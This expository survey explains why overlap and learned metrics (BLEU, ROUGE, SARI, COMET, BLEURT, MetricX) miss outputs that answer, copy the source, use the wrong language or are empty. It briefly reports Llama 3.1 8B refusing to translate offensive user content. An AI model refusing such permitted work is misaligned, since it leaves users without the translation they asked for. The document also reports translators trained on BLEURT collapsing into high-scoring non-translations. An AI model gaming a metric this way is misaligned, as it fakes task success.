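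Some of the remaining answers may be real. In their earlier study, Sun and Miceli-Barone found that older models such as GPT-3 and Llama 2 sometimes answered plain questions, particularly those in English. Between 90% and 93% of outputs ended in a question mark when the models translated into English, compared with 71% to 75% when they translated from English. The researchers suggest that a question is more distracting in the language a model knows best.

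These errors don't overturn the main result for general-purpose models. In the direct version, the share of their outputs ending in a question mark fell from 98% to 62%, the share in the right language fell from 99% to 73%, and their chrF win rate fell from 93% to 63%. These measures have such different weaknesses that they would be unlikely to all drop together unless the models had stopped translating. The exact share of answers, 46%, is less certain.

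### Later models

The systems in the test suite date from 2024 or before, so its answer rates are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026. But the overlap calculations don't depend on the model, so a restated answer to a short question will get the same BLEU whichever model wrote it.

Newer studies have found related failures, mostly in small open models. *ChiKhaPo* (2025), a benchmark of how well models know words across many languages, reports that models asked to translate a sentence often gave background on its topic instead. The researchers made the request as explicit as they could and ended up with different prompts for different models. These changes remove the failure from the results, as Qian and Scherrer's prompt selection does.

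*When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025), a study of translating user-generated content such as social media posts, found that Llama 3.1 8B sometimes refused to translate material it treated as offensive. Refusals reached 8% on two datasets when the prompt included translation guidelines, probably because these included an instruction to preserve profanity. Overlap metrics should detect refusals more easily than restated answers, since an apology shares little text with a translated insult.

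### What a low score can mean

BLEU and chrF come closer to penalising answers in the *ranking* sense than in the other two, since they usually score answers below translations. The exceptions are mainly short questions with full-sentence answers and comparisons between systems of unequal quality.

The absolute level of a BLEU or chrF score is a less reliable sign of this failure, because normal BLEU scores vary so much between languages. GPT-4 scored 26.5 BLEU in Russian, even though about four-fifths of its outputs were labelled as answers. That is slightly higher than the 25.7 that a system called IKUN-C scored when translating plain questions into Icelandic, where 95% of its outputs were labelled as translations. A cut-off strict enough to reject GPT-4's Russian outputs would also reject IKUN-C's Icelandic ones, and in Japanese it would reject most of the systems in the competition.

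Neither metric identifies why a score is low. In their earlier study, Sun and Miceli-Barone got BLEU scores below 10 from Llama 2 when it was asked to translate from English without an example in the prompt. Reading the outputs showed that the model was repeating the English questions. The question-mark measure had missed this because a copied question also ends in a question mark. T5, an older Google model, had a sudden drop in question marks on one set of inputs because its outputs were blank, though the drop looked like the model answering more often.

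A reference-based score can also fall when the model does what the user asked. When Merx and colleagues added instructions about audience and tone to their translation prompts, reference-based scores fell almost everywhere, while LLM judges rated most of the translations higher. A translation adapted for a particular reader differs more from a reference written without that reader in mind.

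## ROUGE in summarising and rewriting

Chin-Yew Lin's *ROUGE* (2004) introduced Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation (ROUGE), a way to compare machine-written summaries with summaries by people. The basic ROUGE score measures how much of the reference occurs in the output, whereas BLEU measures how much of the output occurs in the reference. The paper describes four versions, of which ROUGE-N and ROUGE-L matter most here.

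ROUGE-N counts n-grams:

ROUGE-N = (n-grams of the reference that also occur in the output) / (all n-grams of the reference)

ROUGE-1 uses single words and ROUGE-2 uses pairs. ROUGE-L instead finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series has ℓ words, the output has c words and the reference has r words, then recall is R = ℓ/r, precision is P = ℓ/c, and

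ROUGE-L = 100 × 2PR / (P + R)

Software often combines precision and recall for ROUGE-N in the same way, because recall alone never penalises extra text.

### Copying the source

Suppose a user asks a model to simplify this sentence: "The committee postponed the vote because several members were absent." The reference is "The committee delayed the vote because some members were absent." One model returns the source unchanged, and another writes "Some members were missing, so the committee will vote later."

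| Output | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged source | 80 | 56 | 80 |
| Simpler rewrite | 60 | 33 | 30 |

The copy shares eight of its ten words with the reference, all in the same order. The rewrite shares six, but because it puts the cause first, the longest series in the same order has only three words ("some members were"). All three scores are higher for the model that returned the text unchanged.

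In translation, measuring overlap gives some protection against outputs that copy the source, which is why a copy of the English question about Australia scored zero in BLEU. When the source and output are in the same language, an unchanged copy of the source already overlaps heavily with the reference.

In summarising, ROUGE can penalise copying because the source is usually much longer than the reference. If a model copies a 1,000-word article and the reference has 50 words, recall may be perfect but precision can't exceed 5%, so the combined score stays below 10 out of 100. Copying only the opening sentences avoids this penalty. In rewriting, the source and the reference are usually about equally long, so even copying the whole source doesn't incur it.

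### Text simplification and SARI

Researchers in text simplification borrowed BLEU from translation along with translation methods, and it became their main metric. In 2016 Xu and colleagues argued that it gives high scores to sentences that are close or even identical to the source. Sulem, Abend and Rappoport (2018), in *BLEU is Not Suitable for the Evaluation of Text Simplification*, compared unchanged sentences with versions by four annotators, who split long sentences into shorter ones while keeping them grammatical and preserving the meaning. Two annotators had instructions to split as much as possible, and the other two to split only where this made the sentence simpler. The table shows the results for 70 source sentences, with the annotators' scores averaged.

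| Output | BLEU, one reference | BLEU, eight references | Grammar (1–5) | Meaning (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged source | 59.9 | 94.6 | 4.80 | 5.00 |
| Human splitting | 43.9 | 73.0 | 4.43 | 4.70 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the splitters, because the eight references emphasise simpler vocabulary and contain no split sentences. Even so, 94.6 is a very high score for a system that copies its input unchanged. The copy also gets better human ratings for grammar and meaning, so a simplicity rating is needed to show that it hasn't simplified anything.

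BLEU also did badly on simplicity. Across seven sets of outputs without sentence splitting, its rank correlation with human ratings of simplicity was −0.81 with one reference and −0.59 with eight. It correlated strongly (0.86 and 0.82) with a measure of how few characters the system had changed. Estimates from seven points are rough, but these fit the suspicion of Sulem and colleagues that BLEU was mostly measuring how little a system changed the text.

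Xu and colleagues had proposed a different metric, SARI, which takes the source as an input alongside the output and the references. It scores three kinds of edit separately:

- F_add combines precision and recall for words that the output adds to the source. An added word counts as correct if a reference contains it.
- F_keep does the same for words that the output keeps from the source.
- P_del is the share of the output's deletions that the references also make. It uses precision only, so a system gets no credit for deleting more than it should.

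SARI = 100 × (F_add + F_keep + P_del) / 3

In the committee example, the copy keeps ten words, eight of which the reference also keeps. Its precision for kept words is therefore 0.8, its recall is 1, and F_keep is 0.89. The copy adds and deletes nothing, so if empty parts count as zero, its SARI score on single words is 30. The rewrite gets 0.29 for additions, 0.77 for kept words and 0.40 for deletions, which gives 48. SARI therefore ranks the rewrite above the copy, while ROUGE ranked the copy higher.

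The full metric also uses sequences of two to four words and averages over the lengths, which gives about 39 for the rewrite and 17 for the copy. But an unrelated sentence with no words in common with the source or reference gets about 20, because it omits the whole source and is credited for every sequence that the reference also deletes. SARI therefore detects copying but gives up some protection against unrelated text.

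Sulem and colleagues' results are consistent with this trade-off. For outputs without splitting, SARI correlated positively with simplicity (0.52) but strongly negatively with preservation of meaning (−0.86). When the researchers included the human splits, the correlation with simplicity fell to 0.26, and SARI barely correlated with how simple the sentence structure was.

### Style transfer

In style transfer, a system rewrites a sentence in another style, such as formal English or Shakespeare's, without changing its meaning. Copying the source preserves the meaning perfectly but leaves the style unchanged, while printing any line of Shakespeare matches the style but loses the meaning. Researchers therefore tend to score style, meaning and fluency separately, but both kinds of output can still get a good overall score, depending on how the separate scores are combined.

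Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer (2020), in *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation*, built a deliberately useless system to demonstrate this. On a dataset of formal and informal sentences, it copied the source 40% of the time and otherwise output a random sentence in the target style. They compared it with a system that only copied the source, two leading systems of the time (UNMT and DLSM), and their own paraphrasing system, STRAP.

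| System | Style | Meaning | Fluency | Averaged, then combined | Combined, then averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 5.2 | 80.1 | 88.4 | 33.3 | 4.2 |
| Copy or random sentence | 58.9 | 38.9 | 89.1 | 58.9 | 7.3 |
| UNMT | 78.5 | 49.1 | 52.5 | 58.7 | 20.0 |
| DLSM | 78.0 | 47.7 | 53.7 | 58.5 | 18.6 |
| STRAP | 67.7 | 72.5 | 90.4 | 76.3 | 45.5 |

The fifth column is the geometric mean of the three scores, each averaged over the whole test set. On this measure, the useless system narrowly beats both leading systems. On a second data set, of Shakespeare's plays and modern versions, it beats UNMT but loses to DLSM. The margins are small, but a system that never transfers style shouldn't be competitive.

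The last column multiplies the three scores for each sentence before averaging:

J = average over all sentences of (style × meaning × fluency)

Suppose the system copies one sentence, which scores 0 for style and 1 for meaning, and answers another with a random line, which scores 1 for style and 0 for meaning. Style and meaning then both average 0.5, as if the system had some real but mediocre ability. Multiplying the scores for each sentence before averaging gives zero for both sentences. In this formula, style and fluency are each either 0 or 1 for a sentence, so each is a *gate*, a pass-or-fail check whose failure sets the sentence's whole score to zero.

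The style gate works because a trained classifier checks directly for the requested change, without relying on overlap with a reference. At the time, papers rarely combined such checks with other scores properly. Of the 23 style transfer papers that Krishna and colleagues surveyed, 15 used n-gram metrics such as BLEU to assess meaning, five combined their scores into one number, and only three combined them sentence by sentence.

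### Long answers to questions

The problem extends to tasks where the output isn't a version of the source. In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) examined ROUGE-L on ELI5, a collection of questions and paragraph-length answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". They scored two outputs that made no attempt to answer. One repeated the question five times, and the other was a human answer to another question chosen at random.

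| Output | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Answer to a random question | 16.2 |
| Question repeated five times | 20.0 |
| RAG | 16.1 |
| BART + DPR | 18.5 |
| The researchers' own system | 24.4 |
| Longest human answer | 21.2 |

RAG and BART + DPR were existing systems that retrieve documents before writing an answer. The repeated question scored higher than both on this validation set. On the test set, it scored 16.9, between RAG at 14.1 and BART + DPR at 17.4.

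The researchers' system scored about three points higher than the longest human answer. Yet when volunteers compared the two kinds of answer, they preferred the human one in 68% of cases and the system's in 14%, with the rest tied. Caglayan and colleagues had also found that common metrics usually score system outputs higher than human writing.

Human answers score low partly because each is compared with other people's answers to the same question, and Reddit users can read earlier answers and choose to add something different. This doesn't explain the repeated question's score. The repeated question contains the names and topics that a real answer would mention, and repetition makes it longer, which tends to raise ROUGE-L.

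An unrelated answer can score well with even less in common. For a question about shielding electronics, an unrelated answer about "fast lanes" and "slow lanes" got 19.4, the system's relevant answer got 19.0, and a detailed human answer got 18.6. Any two long English paragraphs share many ordinary words in roughly the same order, and in this example those words were enough to give the unrelated answer the highest score of the three.

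The benchmark that hosted ELI5 set a system's ROUGE-L to zero if its top retrieved document was wrong. This checked the document but not whether the answer used it, so a system could retrieve a good document, ignore it, and still keep its ROUGE-L score. When Krishna and colleagues gave their system random documents instead of relevant ones, its ROUGE-L barely changed, from 24.4 to 24.2.

### Summaries written to an instruction

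"Summarise this article" leaves open what the summary should contain, but "Summarise only the financial risks" limits it to one topic. A general summary would be a poor response to the second instruction, usually a constraint violation because the model has still summarised the article. A summary that left the risks out altogether would be closer to a wrong-task output.

Suppose a company's annual report covers sales, new factories and debt, and the user asks only for the financial risks. The general summary is "Sales rose and two factories opened, but debt doubled." The narrow summary is "The firm doubled its debt and must repay half by June." The two possible references are:

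- *General*: "Sales rose and the firm opened two factories, but its debt doubled."
- *Written for the instruction*: "Debt doubled, and the firm must repay half of it by June."

| Output | ROUGE-1, general reference | ROUGE-1, reference for the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| General summary | 86 | 29 |
| Narrow summary | 52 | 87 |

These scores combine precision and recall. With the general reference, the summary that ignored the instruction scores 34 points higher than the narrow summary, but changing the reference reverses the ranking. Against the general reference, the narrow summary loses recall because it omits the sales and factories, and it loses precision because it includes the repayment date, which was too minor for that reference. The user wanted both the omission and the inclusion.

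*Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2023) introduces InstruSum, a test set for requests of this kind. Each of its 100 items pairs a BBC article with a specific requirement, such as a timeline of one man's experiences in the 1970s or the notable figures from the Prohibition era. The researchers argue that general summarising is too "underconstrained" to separate good systems, because many summaries are acceptable and nothing determines which is better.

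Their human ratings support this. Annotators ranked five summaries per article, four from OpenAI models and one from a model with human corrections. On a scale where 5 is best, GPT-4 averaged 3.97 for overall quality, compared with 2.90 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 2.34 for the older text-davinci-002. Earlier studies of general news summaries had found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about equally good.

The annotators also ranked the summaries by how much required information was missing and how much irrelevant information they contained. Their judgements of overall quality agreed more closely with the ranking for missing information (0.61) than with the ranking for irrelevant information (0.41). People evidently mind omissions more than unrequested extras. They can therefore rate a general summary too highly if it happens to include the requested facts, and a metric that agrees with their ratings will have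 some of the same bias. Irrelevant information was also harder for LLM judges to assess than missing information.

InstruSum shows that instructions expose differences between models, but it doesn't test ROUGE, so it doesn't show how much of the difference an overlap metric would miss.

### How much a better reference helps

A defender of ROUGE could argue that the reference is at fault in the company example. If the reference follows the exact instruction, overlap with it is indirect evidence that the output does too.

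*Towards Better Evaluation of Instruction-Following* (Skopek, Aralikatte and colleagues, 2023) provides the best test of whether ROUGE detects instruction-following failures. The researchers took 100 documents, including emails, news articles and reviews, and had GPT-4 write three instructions for each. Three other models responded to each instruction, and at least three people judged whether each of the 900 responses followed its instruction. The researchers then scored the responses with ROUGE, using references that a stronger model had written for the same document and instruction.

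AUC measures how well each metric separated responses that followed the instruction from those that didn't. It is the chance that a randomly chosen response that follows its instruction scores above one that doesn't, so guessing gives 50%.

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Number of words in the response | 42% |
| ROUGE, references from a PaLM 2 model | 71% |
| ROUGE, references from GPT-4 | 80% |
| Best LLM judge, no reference | 82% |

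With GPT-4's references, ROUGE was about as good as the best LLM judge, given a standard error of around two points. The paper concludes that ROUGE is "not effective" for measuring instruction-following, which seems too harsh for this result. ROUGE can detect much of the difference in instruction-following, but its accuracy depends heavily on who wrote the references. With the weaker references, it scored eight points lower, and its ranking of the three responses to each instruction was only slightly better than chance.

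References written by a model also bias ROUGE towards related models. Two of the three responding models were from the PaLM 2 family. When ROUGE with PaLM 2 references disagreed with people about the best response, its choice included a PaLM 2 response 93% of the time. The figure was about 72% when the same PaLM 2 model judged the responses directly. Similar models tend to use similar wording, and ROUGE gives that wording a higher score whether or not the response is better.

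An AUC of 80% still means that ROUGE scores the wrong response higher in about one such pair in five. The test also doesn't fully match the company example. Skopek and colleagues did not score the responses against general references, so their results don't show how much a tailored reference adds. And the failures were mistakes the three models happened to make, not good general summaries offered in place of narrow ones.

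Tailored references worked less well in the other tasks. Sulem and colleagues used the human splits as references for six sentence-splitting systems. BLEU's correlation with simplicity across the systems was still negative (−0.70), although six systems are too few for much confidence. For individual sentences the correlation was positive but weak (0.17), and similarity to the source, which needs no reference, did slightly better (0.21). ELI5 had about 12 reference answers to each exact question, and repeating the question still outscored real systems.

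The difference is probably due to vocabulary. A summary of the financial risks uses different words from a summary of the whole report because it contains different facts. A split sentence uses nearly the same words as the original, so an output that copies the original unchanged overlaps heavily with even the ideal reference. Long answers have the opposite problem, because two good answers to the same question may share so few distinctive words that common words dominate the score. A tailored reference helps most when the instruction largely determines which words a correct output will contain.

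Scoring with ROUGE is also expensive, because every new instruction needs its own reference and recent test sets contain a great many instructions. *InstructSum* (Nishida, Nishida and Saito, 2026), which is a separate benchmark from InstruSum, uses 3,309 instruction types, with several for each source text. This lets researchers check whether a model changes its summary when the instruction changes. The six model families tested in the paper often added polite, helpful material that nobody had requested.

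*Towards Quantitative Summarization Evaluation* introduces SumBench, a benchmark for documents of up to 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The paper breaks both the instruction and the reference into small parts, then assesses adherence to the instruction, coverage of key points and factual accuracy separately. An accurate general summary could therefore get full marks for accuracy and still fail on adherence, a difference that a single ROUGE score can't show.

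## Learned metrics such as COMET, BLEURT and quality estimation

BLEU and ROUGE often give a good output a low score because its wording differs from the reference. Learned metrics reduce this problem by comparing meanings, so "Wie lautet Australiens Hauptstadt?" should score well against a reference that words the same question differently. But the Canberra reply, which answers the question instead of translating it, is also close in meaning to that reference, since both are about the capital of Australia. Whether a learned metric penalises it depends on how the metric computes its score and which outputs it was trained on.

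### How COMET computes a score

COMET turns the source, the output and the reference into a score in four steps:

1. A *multilingual encoder* processes each text separately. The encoder is XLM-RoBERTa, a neural network that researchers at Facebook had already trained on text in about 100 languages. It represents each word, or piece of a word, as a list of numbers called a vector.
2. COMET pools these into a single vector for each text. Texts with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors, even if they are in different languages.
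3. COMET combines the three vectors into one longer vector.
4. A small neural network called a *regression head* converts the combined vector into the score.

In the original design from 2020, the combined vector is

x = [h; r; h ⊙ s; h ⊙ r; |h − s|; |h − r|]

Here h, s and r are the vectors of the output, source and reference, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors element by element. The last four parts compare the output with the source and with the reference.

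COMET learns what these comparisons imply about quality from translations that people rated for WMT. COMET-22 and COMETKiwi produce scores between 0 and 1. Suppose an annotator gave a translation 70 out of 100 and the model predicts 0.90. Training adjusts the model slightly so that its prediction moves towards 0.70, then repeats this for many other rated translations.

Other learned metrics vary this design. BLEURT compares the output only with the reference. Its developers first trained it to predict automatic scores for reference sentences paired with corrupted versions of them, then trained it on WMT's human ratings. COMET-QE is an early version of COMET that doesn't use a reference. Its successor, COMETKiwi, doesn't use one either, and it encodes the source and output together. MetricX-25 starts from a much larger model, Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, and was trained on WMT ratings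 from 2015 to 2023.

### What the training data leave out

A learned metric is most reliable on texts that resemble its training data. In their study of COMET, Zouhar and colleagues note that this data usually consists of valid machine translations. Most of the systems that produced them could only translate, so the ratings cover many missing clauses and mistranslated words but almost no answers, poems or refusals. COMET still scores such outputs, but it does so by extrapolating from ratings of very different ones.

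COMET also has no input for the instruction or the target language, and more ratings would not fix this. Suppose one user asks for a German translation of the Australia question and another asks for an answer in German. COMETKiwi would give the Canberra reply the same score for both users, although the reply is correct only for the second. COMET could distinguish the two cases only if someone supplied a different reference for each.

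The ratings in COMET's training data directly affect its scores. When Zouhar and colleagues retrained it without the lowest-rated quarter of its English–German translations, its average score for the same German outputs rose from 0.770 to 0.790. Removing the highest-rated quarter instead lowered the average to 0.765. For Chinese, the same changes gave 0.789 and 0.751. Real training data has much larger imbalances of this kind. The average human rating in WMT's data is 0.51 for German–Czech and 0.91 for Hindi–Bengali, so a metric trained on it can become biased toward higher scores for some language pairs.

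### Unrelated text and wrong languages

Zouhar and colleagues also tested COMET-22 on outputs that were completely wrong. They used translations from English into Russian, Ukrainian and Chinese by Online-A, an online engine in WMT's 2023 competition. All three sets had the same English source, so they could, for example, replace the Russian translations with the Ukrainian ones and keep everything else the same. They also tested empty outputs and fluent but unrelated text in the right language, taken from human translations of other sentences.

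| Output | Russian requested | Ukrainian requested | Chinese requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation in the requested language | 0.853 | 0.832 | 0.862 |
| Russian translation | – | 0.807 | 0.655 |
| Ukrainian translation | 0.797 | – | 0.644 |
| Chinese translation | 0.536 | 0.540 | – |
| Unrelated text in the requested language | 0.463 | 0.472 | 0.435 |
| Empty output | 0.316 | 0.329 | 0.391 |

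COMET gets the *ranking* right, on average, in all three columns. It also penalises unrelated text heavily, scoring fluent Russian on another subject 0.39 below a real translation, a gap that is easy to notice when comparing two systems. COMETKiwi does about as well without a reference, scoring real German translations 0.800 and unrelated German 0.333. A learned metric would therefore quickly reveal a system that ignored its input and wrote about something else.

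COMET penalizes output in the wrong language much less when that language is related to the requested one. Its score falls by only 0.025 when a user asks for Ukrainian and gets Russian. When the user asks for Russian, COMET also scores a Chinese translation above Russian text unrelated to the source. This makes sense for a measure of meaning, but neither text is useful to someone who reads only Russian.

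The level of the score is therefore a poor guide. The same engine's genuine translations from Chinese into English scored 0.803, slightly below the 0.807 for Russian in place of Ukrainian. Any single cut-off that rejected the Russian text would also reject the average genuine translation from Chinese. The score also depends on the software version. An outdated COMET package gave Online-A's German translations 0.796, while the current one gave them 0.837, a difference not much smaller than the penalty for Ukrainian in place of Russian.

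Averaging shrinks the penalty further. If a tenth of the Russian outputs were in Ukrainian instead, and those segments were typical of the test set, the average would fall by about 0.006. The score would not help anyone find the cause of the drop.

Learned metrics can also overrate empty outputs. An annotator would give an empty translation zero because it preserves no meaning, but COMETKiwi gives empty English outputs an average of 0.537 when the source is German, compared with 0.447 for fluent but unrelated English. For 8 of the 550 German sources, it scored the empty output above Online-A's real translation, while COMET-22 did so for one. The scores for empty outputs also vary with the source. Zouhar and colleagues recommend setting the scores of empty outputs to zero before averaging, along with the scores of any outputs that a language identification program flags as being in the wrong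 language.

### Copied sources in translation

Reference-free metrics have particular trouble when a model returns its source unchanged. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested this on 1,000 German sentences from WMT, each with two human translations into English. They scored one human translation and a copy of the German source, using the other translation as the reference where a metric needed one.

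| Metric | Human translation | Copied source |
|---|---|---|
| COMET | 0.531 | −0.079 |
| COMET-QE | 0.114 | 0.126 |

These older versions of COMET use different scales from COMET-22, and their scores can be negative, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. COMET clearly penalised the copy. COMET-QE scored it slightly above a professional translation, and did the same on 100 paragraphs from Chinese TED talks (0.073 against 0.062), so it failed even to rank a human translation above untranslated text.

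He and colleagues attribute the result to COMET-QE's multilingual encoder, which doesn't check the language of the output. The encoder places texts with similar meanings close together, so a copy of the source is at least as close to the source as any translation. When a reference is used, the copy is also compared with an English text that it doesn't resemble.

*ACES* (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2022) contains a similar test. It is a challenge set of 36,476 examples covering 146 language pairs and 68 kinds of error. Each example has a source, a reference, a good translation and an incorrect one, and a metric passes if it scores the good translation higher. When the incorrect translation was a copy of the source, most metrics that use a reference did well, but some reference-free metrics almost always scored the copy higher, as the researchers had predicted.

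Among the reference-free metrics, COMETKiwi and MS-COMET-QE-22, a version of COMET trained on ratings in 113 languages, were exceptions and usually scored the real translation above the copy. Amrhein and colleagues suggest that these metrics may have learned to represent the language of a text as well as its meaning. In the second *ACES* paper (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2023), many of the newer reference-free metrics also did better on copies, though a few still failed almost every time. Reference-free metrics can evidently learn to detect copying, but users can't assume that a particular one has.

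### Copied articles in summarising

References don't help in summarisation the way they do in translation, because the article and the reference summary are in the same language. He et al. compared human summaries of news articles with full copies of the articles, using ten other human summaries of each article as references.

| Metric | Human summary | Copied article |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore, recall | 0.266 | 0.332 |
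| BERTScore, precision | 0.181 | −0.177 |
| BERTScore, combined | 0.223 | 0.065 |
| BARTScore, from article to output | −1.376 | −0.368 |
| UniEval, overall | 0.864 | 0.920 |
| COMET | −0.575 | −0.584 |

BERTScore behaves much like ROUGE. An output that copies the full article gets high recall but low precision, which lowers the combined score. Reporting the combined score therefore protects reasonably well against rewarding complete copies.

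BARTScore uses a language model to estimate how probable a text is. The version in the table measures how probable the output is given the article, averaged over its words, and scores closer to zero are better. A copy is highly predictable to a model that has just processed the same text, so it scores much better than a human summary. Averaging also keeps the copy's length from lowering its score. Summing the word scores instead gives about −83 for the human summary and −166 for the copy, which ranks them correctly. But He and colleagues point out that this fix would favour summaries that are too short.

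UniEval, a trained model, answers yes-or-no questions about a summary's coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, and its overall score is the average of the four. The copied article scored higher than the human summary on all of them except fluency, where the two were nearly equal. The researchers concede that a copy doesn't strictly do badly on any of these qualities. A news article is coherent, fluent and consistent with itself, but none of the four scores measures whether it has been shortened.

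UniEval also failed on text with no information from the article. He and colleagues submitted two sentences declaring that the summary was coherent, consistent and relevant, and UniEval gave them 0.905, again more than the human summaries. A version declaring that the summary was *not* coherent, consistent or relevant still got 0.813 overall and beat the human summaries on relevance. ROUGE-L did much better, giving the first version less than half the score it gave the human summaries.

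COMET can't really distinguish a copied article from a summary, as the table shows, although some researchers use it to evaluate summaries. BLEU correlates less well with human ratings than the learned metrics do, but it passed all of the paper's translation tests.

### When quality outweighs language

*ACES* also tests whether metrics penalize outputs in the wrong language. The incorrect output is a human translation into a language related to the requested one, such as Catalan instead of Spanish or Marathi instead of Hindi. The good output is a machine translation into the requested language. A metric therefore has to score the machine translation higher even if it reads less well than the human one.

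Amrhein and colleagues report a correlation that runs from −1 (always wrong) to 1 (always right). The table converts it into the share of the 2,000 examples on which each metric scored the right language higher. Guessing would give about 50%.

| Metric | Uses a reference | Right language scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | yes | 85% |
| BLEURT-20 | yes | 77% |
| COMET-22 | yes | 54% |
| XCOMET (ensemble) | yes | 29% |
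| MetricX-23 | yes | 26% |
| COMETKiwi | no | 35% |
| COMETKiwi-XXL | no | 23% |
| MetricX-23-QE | no | 15% |

The low figures for reference-free metrics are understandable, because these metrics have no information about which language the user wanted, and the human translation is probably the better text. XCOMET and MetricX-23 receive a reference in the right language, yet both scored the wrong-language text higher in more than 70% of cases.

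More capable metrics can do worse on this test, possibly because they are better at comparing meanings across languages. A machine translation may lose part of the meaning, which would make the Catalan text closer in meaning to the Spanish reference. chrF can't compare meanings and succeeds because it counts matching characters.

The choice of training ratings also matters. Google entered two versions of the same MetricX model in 2022. The version trained only on direct assessments got the language right in 76% of cases, but the version also trained on MQM ratings did so in only 44%. A larger pair of models showed a similar drop. The figure for COMET-22 also varies between sources, as the first *ACES* paper implies only 34%. WMT probably ran the full combination of models in 2022 and the simpler public version in 2023.

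The Metric Score Landscape Challenge (MSLC) removes the difference in quality between outputs. In *MSLC24*, Knowles, Larkin and Lo (2024) gave the metrics three outputs for each of ten English texts, with German as the requested language: a human translation into German, a human translation into Spanish, and a mixture of the two that a reader of both languages could follow. A second German translation served as the reference.

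| Metric | Uses a reference | German at least equal to Spanish | Mixture at least equal to Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | yes | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| BLEURT-20 | yes | 10 | 2 |
| COMET-22 | yes | 10 | 3 |
| XCOMET | yes | 10 | 1 |
| MetricX-24 | yes | 10 | 2 |
| COMETKiwi | no | 4 | 1 |
| XCOMET-QE | no | 6 | 2 |
| MetricX-24-QE | no | 10 | 0 |
| GEMBA-ESA | no | 10 | 10 |

With human translations in both languages, every reference-based metric in the table ranked the translations correctly every time. Together with the *ACES* results, this suggests that reference-based learned metrics do penalise the wrong language, but so lightly that a modest difference in translation quality can cancel the penalty. This test is also easier because German and Spanish are less alike than Spanish and Catalan.

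COMETKiwi scored the Spanish text above the German in six of ten cases. MetricX-24-QE never made this mistake, even though it also works without a reference. Its training data included synthetic bad translations, but the MSLC test doesn't show whether they prevented the mistake.

The last column is harder to interpret. Most learned metrics scored a text entirely in Spanish above one partly in German, as if switching languages were worse than never using the right one. chrF and the LLM judge GEMBA-ESA did the reverse in every case.

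The next round tested newer metrics on 18 texts, with Japanese as the source and Chinese as the requested language. Knowles, Larkin and Lo (2025), in *MSLC25*, compared an English text with a mixture of English and Chinese. The results split the metrics cleanly:

- MetricX-25 scored the English text higher in 16 cases, even with a Chinese reference.
- COMETKiwi and UvA-MT, a reference-free metric based on how probable Gemma 3 finds the output, did so in 17.
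- Polycand-2, a version of COMET that also receives other systems' translations of the same source, did so in only one.
- mr7.2.1, a prompted version of Gemma 3, never did so.

All the baseline metrics with a reference, including COMET-22, scored the mixture higher every time.

The samples of 10 and 18 texts are very small, and the researchers describe this part of the work as preliminary. In the 2025 test, people had also translated both the Japanese and the Chinese from the English text, so the English was an unusually complete statement of the meaning. Whether half-Chinese text is better than none depends on the reader. Still, the results agree with those from *ACES*, which used 2,000 examples, and show that the weakness persists in a leading metric from 2025.

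Both MSLC rounds also found odd scores for empty text. In 2024, MetricX-24 and XCOMET gave empty outputs middling to high scores. When the source and reference were both empty but the output wasn't, MetricX-24 scored some outputs above every real translation in WMT's news test. MetricX-25 still gave empty outputs mid-range scores.

### The nearest test to an answered question

*ACES* doesn't directly test the Canberra reply, because none of its 68 kinds of error is an answer to the source. The closest examples are incorrect translations that share most of their words with the reference but mean something else. In one, the reference places a man in Oslo in 1932 and in Zurich in 1936, and the incorrect translation swaps the two cities. The good translation has the facts right but is worded differently from the reference.

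Learned metrics with a reference did little better than chance on these examples. Their average correlation was 0.05 in both 2022 and 2023, meaning they scored the good translation higher in about 53% of cases. Reference-free metrics averaged 0.23 in 2022 and 0.27 in 2023, or 62% and 64% of cases. Amrhein and colleagues conclude that overlap with the reference still considerably influences metrics that are supposed to measure more than overlap.

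The Canberra reply has the same combination of familiar words and altered meaning, which makes it a hard case for COMET, perhaps harder than an answer that shares less wording with the question, such as "Canberra" alone. However, swapping two cities leaves the form of the sentence intact, whereas an answer changes it, and a metric may detect that change more easily. As with BLEU, a reply to a long email would probably be easier to detect.

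### Translators trained on a metric

A metric's blind spots matter more when developers use it to train a translation system, because training searches for whatever scores well. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, did this deliberately to find faults in metrics. They first trained translation models in the usual way and then continued with *minimum risk training*, in which the model produces 12 candidate translations for each source and the metric scores them. Training reduces the expected penalty:

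R = Σ P(ŷ | x) · Δ(ŷ, y)

Here P(ŷ | x) is the probability the model assigns to candidate ŷ given source x, and Δ(ŷ, y) is a penalty that grows as the metric's score against reference y falls. The model therefore gradually makes high-scoring candidates more probable.

When Yan and colleagues trained an English–German model on BLEURT, its BLEURT score rose by 15%, but its BLEU score fell to zero and its COMET score went from positive to negative. The model had largely stopped translating. For more than a third of the 3,003 test sentences, it produced one of two nearly identical passages, both resembling a garbled hotel review, regardless of the source. BLEURT scored one of these passages between 0.83 and 0.90 against three unrelated references, one of which was a single letter. Yan and colleagues call such outputs *universal translations*.

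BLEURT scored this as an improvement, although it is an almost complete failure of task fidelity. The researchers attribute the collapse partly to the translation data, which contains many hotel reviews and so makes sentences of that kind easy for the model to produce. They also suspect that BLEURT's training on large amounts of synthetic data contributed. With BLEURT, the collapse occurred in translation from English into German and Chinese, but not in translation into English.

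Training on BARTScore had a similar result. The German–English model often repeated a single place name over and over. He et al. had found a related flaw when they repeated the last four words of human translations and one version of BARTScore rose with the number of repetitions. A metric based on probability tends to reward repetition because each repeat makes the next one easier to predict.

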